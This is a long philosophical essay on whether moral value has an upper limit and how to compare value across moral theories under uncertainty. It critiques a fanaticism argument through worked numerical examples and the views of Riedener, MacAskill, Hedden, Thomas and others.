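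The inference compares deals evaluated by agents with different credences. The earlier long shot beat its rivals for an agent with a credence of one quarter in fanaticism. An agent whose credence is only one in 10 billion must evaluate all the deals again. For her, the 500 billion units are worth only 50 in expectation. If she divides the rest of her credence equally among the other three views, each lot of 50,000 is worth about 16,667. The 500 billion units no longer beat any of these lots, so the inference fails.

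The argument works with larger prizes. If she receives the prize when fanaticism is true, any amount above 500 trillion units is worth more to her than all three lots of 50,000 together. For a one-in-a-googol chance, the prize must be more than 5 × 10^114 units. So if she weighs the views by expected value in a common unit, her low credence in fanaticism protects her from acting on it only as long as nobody can offer prizes that large.

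### Transitivity

The step from "C beats B" and "B beats A" to "C beats A" uses transitivity, the principle that if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, then X is better than Z. Bentham's Bulldog says that giving this up would have bad consequences. An agent who did so here might prefer C to B, B to A, and A to C. She would pay a little to swap A for B, then B for C, then C for A, and end up where she started with less money. Some philosophers still reject transitivity, usually because of long series of cases in which each seems slightly better than the one before but the last seems much worse than the first. The chain from A to C has only two steps, so that reason has little force here.

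Transitivity applies only if "better" has the same meaning in each comparison. Riedener calls an option "m-better" if it is better in light of the agent's uncertainty about both value and the facts. B can be better than A only in this sense, since each yields nothing on the hypothesis where the other yields something. The case for C over B starts from the claim that C is better if value is unbounded. Since both deals yield nothing if value is bounded, C is also m-better than B. Both comparisons can therefore use "better" in the same sense. An agent who wants to keep A could more plausibly deny that B is better than A, or that long shots are worth taking even if value is unbounded.

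### Whether a cap on value is like a cap on apples

Weighing the deals by credence makes sense if moral uncertainty works like factual uncertainty. Bentham's Bulldog thinks, for example, that a 50% chance that animal suffering isn't bad should count the same as a 50% chance that animals don't suffer. By the same reasoning, a possible cap on value should count the same as a possible cap on how much value the universe can hold. If that is right, the calculations for apples also apply to happy lives. With a hard cap of unknown size, each further life would then be worth the agent's credence that the cap leaves room for it.

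The parallel has some appeal. Riedener pairs the choice between Martha and Baldwin with one in which Raphael doesn't know whether his pill is a painkiller or a deadly poison. The pill is in fact a painkiller, so giving it to Martha would do her good, but given what he knows, it is better not to risk her life to treat a headache. In both cases, we can judge his options by how things really are or by the risks he runs given his uncertainty. We use the same decision theory for uncertainty about the weather and about elections, and we would need a special reason to use a different one for uncertainty about morality.

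But expected value calculations need quantities, and Riedener considers where these come from. Suppose someone claims that saving Edward's life is 3.7 times as good as saving Charlotte's. She can explain that saving ten people like Edward would be exactly as good as saving 37 people like Charlotte. This explanation works because a single theory of value ranks both results. To compare A with B, however, the agent has to know how a gain on one theory compares with a gain on another, and neither theory ranks the two together. *Uncertainty and Utilitarianism* makes a related argument under the same condition. If differences in value can be compared across theories, it is hard to defend always acting on the theory one finds most likely, because a slightly less likely theory may have much more at stake.

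The choice between 500,000 lives for sure and a 1% chance of a billion can depend on how the two theories' units compare. Let k be the number of units on the bounded theory that are worth as much as one unit on the unbounded theory. The table above set k at 1. For any k, the gamble gains 9,500,000 × k if value is unbounded and loses 383,469 if it is bounded. With equal credences, the agent should gamble only if k is more than about 1/25. Changing k doesn't affect how either theory ranks any prospect, so an agent could know both theories' rankings in full and still not know whether to gamble.

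A larger prize can make up for a small k. If k is one in a thousand, raising the prize from a billion lives to 39 billion makes the gamble better again, and for any fixed k above zero, some prize is large enough. The argument depends on such a k existing and staying the same as the prizes grow.

With apples, k is 1 because an apple counts as one apple whether or not there is a cap. The animal case also offers a natural way to set k. Someone unsure whether animal suffering matters can hold the badness of human suffering constant, since both views she is considering agree about that. It is harder to find such a point of agreement between a theory on which each new life adds as much value as the last and one on which each new life adds a little less than the last.

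## The common unit the argument needs

Bentham's Bulldog finds it intuitive that deal B, which pays 10 billion units if value is unbounded, beats deal A, which pays 50,000 units if value is bounded. He asks why a bound should affect how much anyone cares about a fixed quantity of value. It shouldn't if a unit is the same amount of value in both deals, and B is then 200,000 times as good as A for someone with equal credence in the two hypotheses. But he doesn't say what fixes the size of a unit. If a unit is worth more than 200,000 times as much on the bounded theory as on the unbounded one, A is the better deal for that person.

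In a choice about happy lives, two ordinary ways of setting the scale can differ by a factor of 10,000, which is enough to reverse the decision. A factor of 200,000 is therefore less far-fetched than it may seem.

### One choice on two scales

In a version of the earlier choice with happy lives in place of apples, an agent chooses between 10^14 lives for sure and a 1% chance of 10^18. She knows that 10^18 lives could exist, but she is unsure how much they would be worth. On the uncapped theory, every life adds as much value as the first. On the capped theory, this is true only up to 10^14 lives, after which further lives add nothing. She has credence q in the uncapped theory and 1 − q in the capped one, and she maximises expected choiceworthiness.

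If the first life is worth 1 on both theories, the numbers are the same as for apples.

| First life worth 1 on both | Uncapped theory | Capped theory |
|---|---|---|
| 10^14 lives for sure | 10^14 | 10^14 |
| 1% chance of 10^18 lives | 10^16 | 10^12 |
| Gamble minus sure thing | +9.9 × 10^15 | −9.9 × 10^13 |

As with the apples, the gamble wins when 100q > 1 − q, so q must exceed 1/101.

Now suppose instead that the best feasible outcome, 10^18 lives, is worth 1 on both theories. Then 10^14 lives are worth 1 on the capped theory, because lives beyond that number add nothing, and one ten-thousandth on the uncapped theory.

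| Best outcome worth 1 on both | Uncapped theory | Capped theory |
|---|---|---|
| 10^14 lives for sure | 0.0001 | 1 |
| 1% chance of 10^18 lives | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Gamble minus sure thing | +0.0099 | −0.99 |

The gamble is now the better option when q × 0.0099 is greater than (1 − q) × 0.99. That gives q > 100(1 − q), so q must exceed 100/101.

An agent whose credence in the uncapped theory lies anywhere between about 1% and 99% should therefore gamble on the first scale and keep the sure thing on the second. Both theories rank every prospect exactly as before. The only change is in how much the first life is worth on the capped theory compared with the uncapped one. Call this ratio a. (It is 1 divided by the k of the previous section.) Matching the first life sets a at 1, and matching the best outcome sets it at 10,000. For any a, the gamble wins when 100q > a(1 − q), or

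q > a / (a + 100).

MacAskill (2019), in *Practical ethics given moral uncertainty*, warns against arguing straight from moral uncertainty to practical conclusions, partly because one can reasonably endorse several ways of comparing theories. In this case, two of those ways support opposite choices for almost everyone who is seriously unsure whether value has an upper limit.

### Matching the first life

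The argument for setting a at 1 is that the theories seem to disagree only about the lives after the first 10^14, much as two views about animals can agree about people. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) gives a numerical example of the disagreement about animals, comparing a utilitarianism that counts only humans with one that counts all sentient creatures.

In their example, an animal's life has half the value of a human's. A world with 100 humans and 800 other animals is then worth 100 on the humans-only theory and 500 on the broader one. Someone who came to accept the broader theory would find the world much more valuable than she had thought. If we instead make the best outcome worth 100 on both theories, the 100 humans are worth only 20 on the broader one. She would then have to care less about people in order to start caring about animals, which seems wrong. It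 seems equally wrong that someone who stops believing in a cap on value should have to think less of the lives she already valued.

This reasoning depends on the hard cap, under which every life up to the limit counts equally. Suppose value instead levels off along the asymptotic curve from earlier, with its limit M at 10^14. The first life still adds 1, but life number 6 × 10^14 adds only about 0.0025. If the agent assumes that this later life is worth the same on both theories, a is about 403. An agent with equal credences should keep the sure thing on this curve once a exceeds about 159, so her decision can depend on which life she matches. It isn't clear why someone in an already populous world should match the first life and not the next one.

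MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord find the same problem when comparing utilitarianism with prioritarianism, which gives more weight to benefits for people who are badly off. If the prioritarian value of a life is the square root of its length in years, saving a 16-year-old who will live nine more years adds 9 units of value on the utilitarian theory and √25 − √16 = 1 on the prioritarian one. Saving a 64-year-old who will live nine more years also adds 9 utilitarian units, but only about half a prioritarian unit. One prioritarian unit is therefore worth 9 utilitarian units if we assume that the theories value the younger person's extra years equally, but about 17 if we assume this about the older person's.

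### Matching the best outcome

Matching best outcomes is based on the different idea that no theory should get more influence merely because its numbers are bigger. The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed that all theories should have the same amount at stake in every choice. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord report that he compared this to counting every qualified voter's vote equally, however strongly each voter feels.

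Lockhart's rule equates the best and worst available options across theories, which need not be the best and worst outcomes. When there are only two options, the gap between them is therefore the same size on every theory. The agent above would then gamble if q were above one half, following whichever theory she found more likely. Matching best outcomes favors the gamble less, because it also takes into account how far each option falls short of the best result.

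It also means that a bigger prize can't make a long shot worth taking. Suppose the gamble offers a 1% chance of N lives, and N lives are worth 1 on both theories. However large N is, the gamble gains less than 0.01 on the uncapped theory and loses 0.99 on the capped one, so it is better only if q is above 0.99. For a one-in-a-million chance, q would have to be above 0.999999. But if a stays at 1, then for any q above zero, a large enough prize makes the gamble better.

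The drawback is that the relative worth of a life on the two theories now depends on what is feasible. If the best feasible outcome fell from 10^18 lives to 10^15, a would fall from 10,000 to 10, although nobody would have learned anything about the value of lives. Matching the best *possible* outcome, whether or not anyone could bring it about, could avoid this, but Hedden (2016) points out in *Does MITE Make Right?* that there may be no best possible outcome. For a utilitarian, an act that creates more happiness is always better, without limit.

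Matching best outcomes also gives stranger results when the cap is lower. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord imagine Meursault, who reads nihilist books and stops valuing first art, then other people, and finally his own happiness. He naturally thinks the world contains less and less value. But if every theory must have the same range, each loss makes the remaining things matter more, until at the last step everything becomes worthless at once. Likewise, if a theory caps value at a single life, matching best outcomes would make that life worth as much as 10^18 lives on the uncapped theory.

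Some philosophers worry that without a rule of this kind, theories that assign large numbers will outweigh the rest. Hedden's example is a policy that would raise the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion and halve average happiness. Total happiness would double. If a unit of total happiness is worth the same as a unit of average happiness, an agent should support the policy unless she is more than 99.9999999916% sure that only the average matters. Rescaling the theories doesn't remove the problem, because it only changes how large a population increase must be before the total view prevails. Hedden thinks any choice of that threshold is arbitrary.

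MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord don't accept swamping as an objection to a comparison. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Until physicists had done the calculations, that hypothesis would have dominated any estimate of the test's expected utility. Nobody would infer that destroying the planet would be less bad if Teller were right. This is a good reply to someone who adjusts the scale merely to avoid an unwelcome conclusion, but it gives no positive reason to set a at 1.

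### The mirror-image argument

In the online discussion of the stranger who claims to be a god, one participant reversed the argument from higher stakes to conclude that you should assume your utility is bounded. With a bounded utility function, an infinite reward counts for no more than some finite one. Judged by that function, having an unbounded one gains you nothing and costs you money whenever a mugger comes along.

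The participant offered this as a parody. Both arguments use one of the two disputed functions to calculate how much utility each would yield. The participant said that using the unbounded function this way amounts to giving it a probability of 1, but allowed in the same comment that expected utility might be a fair guide to smaller questions, such as whether to care about some object at all. This exception makes sense, because the rest of a person's values can serve as a fixed scale for those questions.

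The situation resembles the two-envelope problem. You choose one of two sealed envelopes, knowing that one contains twice as much money as the other. If yours contains x, the other contains either 2x or x/2. If these are equally likely, the expected amount in the other envelope is 1.25x. It therefore seems that you should swap, but by the same reasoning you should then swap back.

The mistake is to treat x as a fixed amount. If the envelopes contain $10 and $20, x is 10 when the other envelope holds 2x, and x is 20 when the other holds x/2. Counted in dollars, the expected amount in each envelope is $15.

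The same thing can happen with lives. Suppose the agent has equal credence in the capped and uncapped theories. She also cannot decide between the two scales, so she thinks a is equally likely to be 1 or 10,000.

| What she holds fixed at 1 | Average worth of the first life on the other theory | Gamble's gain if uncapped | Gamble's loss if capped |
|---|---|---|---|
| First life on the uncapped theory | about 5,000 | 9.9 × 10^15 | about 5 × 10^17 |
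| First life on the capped theory | about 0.5 | about 5 × 10^15 | 9.9 × 10^13 |

In the first row, the loss is about fifty times the gain, so she should keep the sure thing. In the second, the gain is about fifty times the loss, so she should gamble. Her credences about a are the same in both rows, so averaging over her uncertainty about the scale doesn't settle whether she should gamble unless she has a measure that, like dollars, doesn't belong to either theory.

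### The denial that there is a common scale

Hedden doubts that any such measure exists. A theory of value usually only ranks outcomes and prospects. Rescaling the capped theory doesn't change its ranking, so the ranking can't show which scale is correct. *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* is fairly optimistic about finding a solution, but grants that without one we couldn't average values across theories, just as we can't average inches with degrees Celsius.

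Riedener quotes other philosophers with similar doubts. John Broome says that averaging total and average well-being would be like averaging a distance and a speed. James Hudson imagines someone who is unsure whether pleasure or self-realisation is the only good, but is certain that one of the two is worthless, so no exchange rate between them could reflect what she believes. Neither objection fits the present case very well, because on both the capped and the uncapped theory, happy lives are valuable and 10^14 of them are worth 10^14 times as much as one. These should be among the easiest theories to compare, yet their rankings still don't fix a.

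If no comparison holds, then B is neither better nor worse than A, and maximising expected choiceworthiness gives no guidance about the 10^18 lives, so Bentham's Bulldog's argument fails at its third step. But denying that the theories can be compared is hard to accept, as one of Riedener's examples shows. Suppose someone is 99% sure that the welfare of all animals matters and gives 1% to the view that only human welfare does. She can give a million mammals long, happy lives but cause one person to suffer a hangnail, or she can spare the person and let the mammals live in agony. If the two theories can't be compared, her uncertainty gives her no reason to prefer the first option.

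That is hard to believe, and Hedden himself allows that we may have intuitions about extreme cases. Riedener concludes that at least some comparisons hold. That conclusion doesn't establish which ones, and an agent could agree about the hangnail while having no idea whether a is 1 or 10,000.

Another response is to do without theories. *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* favours a proposal by the philosopher Jennifer Carr, on which an agent divides her credence directly among hypotheses about how choiceworthy each option is. *Normative Uncertainty without Unjustified Value Comparisons* replies that this does not help justify the comparisons. In the choice about lives, the agent would still need a reason to think that the sure thing's advantage if value has a cap is a hundredth of the gamble's advantage if it has none, rather than a hundred times as large.

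### A universal scale, and amplified theories

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord argue that there is a scale of choiceworthiness that does not depend on any particular theory. They compare it to mass. On one view of mass, the basic facts are relations between objects, such as one being heavier than another, so doubling the mass of everything would change nothing. On the rival view, each object has its own amount of mass, so doubling the mass of everything would make a different world. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord take the second view of choiceworthiness, on which the amount an option has if one theory is true can be larger than, smaller than or equal to the amount it has if another is true.

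This allows a theory to have amplified versions, which rank all options and prospects the same way as the original but make every difference in choiceworthiness larger by the same factor.

The example of Sophie is meant to show that amplification makes sense. Sophie thinks the welfare of her family and friends matters more than that of strangers, but then decides that everyone's welfare matters equally. She may have concluded that family ties add nothing, so her family matters less than she thought. Or she may have concluded that everyone is in effect her family, so strangers matter more than she thought. She ranks her options as a utilitarian would in both cases, but the stakes are higher in the second. It might be fitting for her to feel disappointed in the first case and newly connected to strangers in the second.

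A capped theory could have high stakes for a similar reason. Someone might think that lives have extra value in a world that can contain only a limited amount of good. In the choice above, if a is 1, the gamble gains 100 times as much on the uncapped theory as it loses on the capped one. If the agent has equal credence in the uncapped theory and in a capped theory amplified more than 100 times, she should therefore keep the sure thing. Bounded value can involve higher stakes than unbounded value in a particular choice because the bound itself can be high.

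On this account there is no further question of how the capped and uncapped theories "really" compare. Each amplification is a separate theory, and the agent must decide how much credence to give it using the same intuitions and arguments as in the rest of ethics. She should give very little to a version on which each life matters a million times more than she supposed. This account also removes the two-envelope puzzle. In the first row of the table, the agent knows what a life is worth if there is no cap but is unsure what it is worth if there is one. In the second row, it is the other way round. On a universal scale these are different states of belief, which is why they call for different choices.

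Even a little credence in high amplifications can greatly raise the q needed for the gamble. Suppose the agent holds the uncapped theory's place on the scale fixed and splits her credence in the capped theory between two versions, giving nine tenths to the one with a = 1 and one tenth to the one with a = 10,000. The average of a is then about 1,001, and the q needed rises from 1/101 to about 0.91.

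MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord use the same effect to defend lying in a case where Doug can save ten lives by doing so. Doug is almost certain of utilitarianism but has a tiny credence in a theory on which lying is infinitely worse than letting people die. If the theories agree about the value of saving a life, even that tiny credence is enough to rule out lying. If they agree instead about how wrong a lie is, saving the ten lives matters infinitely more on utilitarianism than lying does on either theory, so Doug should lie. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord suggest that he split his credence between these two ways of comparing the theories. Even a modest share for the second makes lying the better option.

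Amplification alone doesn't prevent fanaticism, since for any fixed a, some prize is large enough to outweigh the capped theory. It can also create another form of fanaticism. Suppose the agent gives half her credence in the capped theory to the version amplified 10 times, a quarter to the one amplified 100 times, an eighth to the one amplified 1,000 times, and so on. These versions add 5, 25, 125 and so on to the average of a, so that average is infinite. If the uncapped theory's place on the scale is fixed, no finite prize can then make the gamble better, even though every version of the capped theory bounds value. She can avoid this by letting her credence fall faster than the amplification grows, as the apple-maximiser had to for high caps.

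Riedener rejects the idea behind the universal scale. He imagines two people who agree about the relative importance of everything, but one feels more strongly about all of it, from hangnails to earthquakes. On an absolute scale, at least one of them must be wrong about how much everything matters. To Riedener, one simply seems more emotional. His objection is strongest when applied to someone who is certain of one theory. Sophie can compare her new view with her previous one, so she can make sense of higher stakes without an absolute scale.

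### Riedener's construction

Riedener starts with what a comparison means. On his account, for *a* to have a certain value is just for certain prospects to be better than others in light of the agent's uncertainty, or "m-better". This leaves open what makes them m-better. He rejects the view that it is simply up to the agent, because she could then decide on a whim that pleasure would be worth 113.27 times as much if beauty had value too.

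He proposes instead that comparisons result from ideal reasoning by norms that already govern belief. Under these norms, one should prefer simpler sets of credences, respond to new evidence with the smallest change that accommodates it, and hold beliefs that support each other, including any beliefs about why one might have been wrong.

Suppose the agent has always thought that each life adds as much value as the last, and then hears a good argument for a hard cap at 10^14. The simplest response is to keep the value she has always given to lives below the cap, so a is 1. To set a at 10,000, she would have to think that she might have been undervaluing every ordinary life by a factor of 10,000. She could justify this if she could explain how she had made such a mistake, but the fact that the gamble could produce 10^18 lives doesn't explain it.

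When value levels off gradually, the same norms suggest matching the worth of the lives she has been dealing with, in a world of about 8 billion people, because that is the smallest change. If the limit M is 10^14, those lives are still near the start of the curve, and a is almost exactly 1. If M is only a billion, the next life adds much less than the first, and holding its worth constant sets a at about 3,000. On Riedener's view, which life to match may also vary from person to person, since it depends on what each believed before.

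Hedden objects that an earlier version of Riedener's approach, and a similar proposal by Jacob Ross, are circular because they derive the comparison from what an uncertain agent should do, which is what we needed the comparison to work out. The objection would succeed if someone first decided that the gamble was right and then inferred that a is below 100. But the norms of simplicity and conservatism don't refer to the gamble, so the agent can use them to choose a before she faces it. It is less clear whether they are precise enough. They favour 1 over 10,000 for a hard cap, but they offer little guidance to someone who finds the two theories equally natural and has no settled belief to preserve.

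### Whether pairwise comparisons are enough

When a reader objected that the theories share no scale, Bentham's Bulldog replied that his argument doesn't need one. It is enough to find something on one theory that is clearly better than something on the other. Suppose someone has a credence of one half in fanaticism and one half in bounded views. Creating 10,000 happy people if value is bounded is less good than creating 10 trillion people if it is unbounded. That is less good than a one-in-a-googol chance of infinitely many people if value is unbounded. So the long shot beats the 10,000 people. (The reply in fact speaks of 10 trillion "suffering" people, presumably a slip.)

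Bentham's Bulldog is right that the argument doesn't need an exact unit. At equal credence, the comparison between 10,000 and 10 trillion people holds for any a below a billion, and one can be confident of that without knowing what a is. But this still compares value across theories, so anyone who denies that such comparisons are possible will reject it along with the precise ones. His own post says that uncertainty between deontology and consequentialism is harder to handle because they deal in "incommensurable units", which suggests that he needs the theories to have something in common.

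The comparison also doesn't settle the choice about 10^18 lives. An agent who sets a at 10,000 can agree that 10 trillion people on the uncapped theory beat 10,000 on the capped one, but with equal credences she should still keep the sure thing. To change her mind, Bentham's Bulldog would have to persuade her that gaining 9.9 × 10^15 lives' worth of value if there is no cap is better than gaining 9.9 × 10^13 lives' worth if there is one. At equal credences, that means persuading her that a is below 100, which she denies.

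A larger prize would help his argument if a stays fixed. Even if she knows only that a is below a billion, a 1% chance of 10^25 lives beats a sure 10^14 for any such a. But if she sets the two theories' best outcomes equal in value, a large enough prize reverses his first comparison. With a cap of 10^14, 10,000 people are worth one ten-billionth of the best outcome on the capped theory. Once the best feasible outcome exceeds 10^23 lives, 10 trillion people are worth less than one ten-billionth of the best outcome on the uncapped theory, so the 10,000 count for more. His chain of comparisons therefore assumes a common scale on which a bigger prize doesn't change how much smaller goods are worth on one theory relative to the other. This assumption is plausible, and it is a good reason not to equate the best outcomes.

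## Whether value can be counted as apples can

A reader who commented on the apple post rejected its comparison altogether. Anyone can count apples, but we judge the excellence of a life or the importance of an action, and the reader sees no reason to think that such judgements come in units. Two apples and two pears have no natural sum. And even if value were just like apples, nobody has a reason to want an arbitrarily large number of apples.

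Bentham's Bulldog replied that the apples were only a brief illustration, unconnected to the rest of the argument. But the outcomes of deals A, B and C are measured in "units of value", so the doubt about units applies to them too.

It doesn't matter that nobody wants endless apples, because we can work out what an agent with that aim should do without sharing it. Adding apples to pears is a harder problem. We can add two apples and two pears by measuring something they share, such as their weight in grams, so we need to know whether amounts of goodness add up as weights do.

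### What lets amounts add up

Measurement theory studies when numbers can represent features of things. Its standard account of length starts from what people can do with rods without a ruler. The table lists the main conditions and what each would mean for worlds containing happy lives.

| Condition | Rods | Happy lives |
|---|---|---|
| Putting together | Two rods laid end to end make a longer one | Two groups of people can live in one world |
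| Order | Of any two rods, one is longer or they match | Of any two worlds, one is better or they are equally good |
| Additivity | Adding the same rod to both sides never changes which side is longer | Adding the same people to both worlds never changes which is better |
| No unreachable amounts | Enough copies of a short rod exceed any long one | Enough slightly good lives outweigh any great good |

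If rods meet these conditions and a few technical ones, we can give every rod a number so that the number for a combined rod is the sum of the numbers for its parts. We can choose any rod as the unit, just as we can measure in inches or centimetres, and that choice fixes all the other numbers. An order alone is not enough to give numbers that add in this way. Cups of water can be ordered by temperature, but pouring together two cups at 40 degrees doesn't make water at 80 degrees.

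Many kinds of value cannot be put together and counted as apples can. It is hard to see what it would mean to add the excellence of a life to the importance of an action. Happy lives are easier to count, since a world can contain more or fewer of them.

The order may also have gaps. Someone may be unable to say whether a world with more art is better than one with more friendship, yet unwilling to call them equally good. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay on how good the future could be, sets aside moral views with such gaps in order to give every outcome a single number.

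On "lexical" views, some goods are worth more than any amount of certain others. If no number of cups of tea could make up for losing a friendship, a single score can't measure both. We would need separate scores for friendship and tea, and would use the tea score only to break ties. Value could still lack an upper limit, because there could always be another friendship.

Additivity requires the exchange rate between goods to stay the same whatever else one has. Suppose someone thinks that two pears are exactly as good as three apples, whatever else is in the bowl. For her, two apples and two pears are as good as five apples. But if she values a pear more when she has only apples, no fixed value per fruit gives the right total.

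### What a ranking leaves open

Suppose we know only that more happy lives are always better. We could give n lives the value n, which has no limit, or the value n/(1 + n), which is always below 1. For one, two, three and nine lives, the second formula gives 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and 9/10. Both formulas rank every pair of populations the same way, so the ranking can't show whether value has a limit.

Physics has a similar pair of measures. According to relativity, no rocket can reach the speed of light. A rocket could leave Earth at half that speed and launch a smaller rocket straight ahead at half the speed of light relative to itself. The smaller rocket could launch another in the same way, and so on. Physicists can describe the latest rocket's motion relative to Earth by its speed or by its rapidity, which is calculated from the speed.

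| Launches | Speed, as a fraction of light speed | Rapidity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.10 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 1.65 |
| 10 | 0.99997 | 5.49 |

Speed has an upper limit and rapidity doesn't, but both describe the motion of the same rockets, so two physicists who used different measures would not be disagreeing about anything. Rapidity is useful because each launch adds the same amount to it, while speed gives the distance covered in an hour.

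The claim that value is unbounded has little meaning until we know what the numbers used to measure value represent besides the ranking of outcomes. They might represent how the values of a world's parts add up, or which risks are worth taking for a better outcome.

### Numbers from preferences about risk

Preferences about risk can give us numbers for value without any counting. Suppose a town councillor thinks a library would be better for the town than a swimming pool, and a pool better than neither. She also thinks a pool for certain is exactly as good as a 20% chance of a library and an 80% chance of neither. If "neither" is worth 0 and the pool is worth 1, the library is worth 5, because 0.2 × 5 = 1. That number comes only from her judgements and doesn't require the library to contain units of value that she could count.

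Forethought defines amounts of value by comparing gambles with certain outcomes. It counts an excellent future as more than twice as good as another future if a 50–50 gamble between the excellent future and human extinction is better than the other future for certain. The method works if a person's preferences cover every pair of prospects, are transitive, and meet two further conditions, continuity and independence. Continuity requires that if one outcome is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, some gamble between the first and third is exactly as good as the second. Independence requires that mixing the same further prospect into two others, at the same odds, never changes which is better.

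This gives a meaning to the claim that value has no upper limit. The claim is true for the councillor exactly when her preferences are fanatical. Replacing n with n/(1 + n) can now change how she ranks her options. Suppose she can either create one life for sure or take a gamble with an even chance of creating three lives or none. If the value of n lives is n, the gamble has the higher expected value, 1.5 against 1. If it is n/(1 + n), the sure life does, 0.5 against 0.375.

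But if amounts of value are defined by the risks worth taking, we can't use them to explain why those risks are worth taking. Beckstead and Thomas make this point about people who refuse long shots. The natural explanation for refusing is that, past some point, a bigger prize makes things only slightly better, and this assumes that "how much better" already has a meaning. The argument for acting as if value had no limit needs the same assumption. If "more is at stake" only means that the agent would accept worse odds, it gives her no reason to accept them.

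Adding up people and comparing gambles might give value the same scale. In *Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance*, Gustafsson, Spears and Zuber (2023) use weak dominance principles and other axioms to derive a rule that ranks prospects by their expected total well-being. A typical dominance principle is that a prospect is better if it turns out better in every possible state of the world. Under their rule, both methods give the same numbers, which have no upper limit if there can always be another happy person.

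Someone who adds up well-being without limit can still have bounded utility, but her utility must then be a curved function of the total, according to the abstract of a talk at the Australian National University. She has to reject at least one of the axioms of Gustafsson and colleagues.

### From separability to unbounded value

In a 2022 handbook chapter, *Separability in Population Ethics*, Thomas describes separability as roughly the principle that we can compare two outcomes while ignoring anyone whose existence and welfare are the same in both. This is the additivity condition applied to people. On a stronger version, the amount of value that one part of the world adds doesn't depend on the other parts.

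The stronger version implies that value has no upper limit, provided there could always be one more equally happy life. Let v be the amount that one such life adds to a world, with v greater than 0. By separability, a second life just like it also adds v, whoever else exists, and so does each further one, so n such lives add nv. For any number X, nv is greater than X once n is greater than X/v.

The argument only requires the extra lives to be conceivable. The physical limits that Sandberg and Manheim describe restrict how much of this value anyone can bring about, but not how good a larger world would be.

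Thomas's weaker version doesn't go as far on its own. An agent who values n lives at n/(1 + n) agrees that an extra happy life is an improvement no matter who else exists. Thomas uses a theorem to explain how separability leads to total utilitarianism and related views, which can rank outcomes by adding up a number for each person. But any increasing function of that sum, including a bounded one, gives the same ranking.

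Under the bounded function, an agent's choice under risk can depend on people whom neither option affects. If nobody else exists, she prefers one new life for certain to an even chance of three or none. If 100 other people exist, she prefers the gamble, which has an expected utility of about 0.99024, compared with 0.99020 for the certain life.

The asymptotic curve M(1 − e^(−n/M)) passes this test, because the existence of 100 other people shrinks every possible gain by the same proportion. It fails when the existence of the other people is also a matter of chance. Suppose M is 1,000, and a distant galaxy contains 10,000 people if a coin lands heads and none if it lands tails. We can either create a million lives if the coin lands heads, or create 500 lives in a special case of tails that has a probability of one in a thousand.

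| Expected gain | Distant galaxy always empty | 10,000 people there on heads |
|---|---|---|
| A million lives on heads | 500 | 0.02 |
| 500 lives, with probability 1/1,000 | 0.39 | 0.39 |

If the galaxy is empty, an even chance of a million lives is far better than a one-in-a-thousand chance of 500. But if the galaxy is populated when the coin lands heads, the world is then already so close to the upper limit on value that a million more lives add almost nothing. In that case, we should prefer the one-in-a-thousand chance of 500 lives.

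Beckstead and Thomas prove a more general result. If a tiny loss of probability can outweigh any gain in the size of a payoff on some theory, then on that theory, what might exist in another galaxy can sometimes mean that creating a trillion times as many lives with a trillion times the probability is not better. A comment on *Concerns with difference-making risk aversion* states that bounded utility therefore can't satisfy separability for uncertain prospects.

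Many people find separability compelling before they see any of this. Baker quotes the philosopher Bradley Monton, who says we can always imagine more "sweet little orphans" who would benefit from a decision, and that the well-being of the added orphans matters as much as that of the others. Monton thinks we should ignore very small probabilities, which avoids fanaticism, but he still finds it ethically wrong to let value level off. Beckstead and Thomas ask us to imagine greatly improving the lives of the hundreds of millions of people in extreme poverty. It isn't plausible that many good things happening in remote galaxies long ago would make this improvement trivial.

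*Separate people have independent value*, an online essay, gives a reason that also answers part of the reader's complaint about counting. It argues that we should care about each person separately rather than about big globs of value. Fudge can substitute for chocolate, but one person can't substitute for another, so someone who cares about five people individually has five reasons to save them. On this account, we count the people we have reason to help, and we don't need to believe in a substance called value.

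This supports adding up existing people whose lives are in danger more directly than it supports adding up people who would not otherwise exist. If nobody creates the billionth orphan, that orphan never exists and so loses nothing. One could care about each actual person separately and still think the case for creating more people weakens as the population grows.

Separability also has problems when applied to every prospect. Russell found that plausible general versions count against fanaticism, while restricted versions support it when combined with stronger additional assumptions. Anyone who argues from separability that value has no limit must therefore explain why it should hold only in the restricted form.

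### Variety and duplicate lives

Separability fails if a life adds less value when others like it already exist. Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft by MacAskill based on work with the philosopher Christian Tarsney, defends such a view. MacAskill compares two worlds with the same vast number of people. In Variety, everyone has a very good life and hardly any two lives are alike. In Homogeneity, everyone is an exact copy of the best-off person in Variety, living the same life. He thinks Variety is better.

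This conflicts with two common principles. The first is that making someone better off and no one worse off is an improvement, so raising everyone in Variety to the level of its best-off person would make it better. The second is that two worlds are equally good if they have the same number of people at each level of welfare. The improved Variety would then be exactly as good as Homogeneity, so Homogeneity would be better than the original Variety. MacAskill avoids this result by denying that levels of welfare are all that matter.

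He gives several examples in support. Michelangelo's *David* seems more valuable than any later copy. Most people who could live for an extraordinarily long time would rather have many wonderful experiences than repeat the best one forever, even if they would never be bored. A world that endlessly repeats one superb moment and leaves out another that is very slightly less good seems to have lost something.

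MacAskill illustrates the Saturation View by picturing the possible kinds of experience as points on a colour wheel lit by tiny lamps. Each good experience sends current to the lamps at and near its own point. Each extra bit of current adds less brightness than the last, and no point can exceed a fixed maximum brightness. The value of the world is the total brightness of the wheel, minus a similar total for bad experiences.

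In a simplified version, lives fall into separate kinds, and the value of each kind follows the asymptotic curve with a limit of 1,000. A million happy lives are then worth about 1,000 if they are all of one kind, and about 632,000 if they are spread evenly over a thousand kinds.

In this version, total value is bounded only if the number of kinds is also limited. If people could always discover a new kind of good life, total value would grow without limit even though the value from each kind levelled off. Forethought treats the range of possible experiences as limited, but that doesn't follow from the intuition that copies matter less. Someone could agree that extra copies of the *David* matter less and still think there is no limit to the number of different statues worth making.

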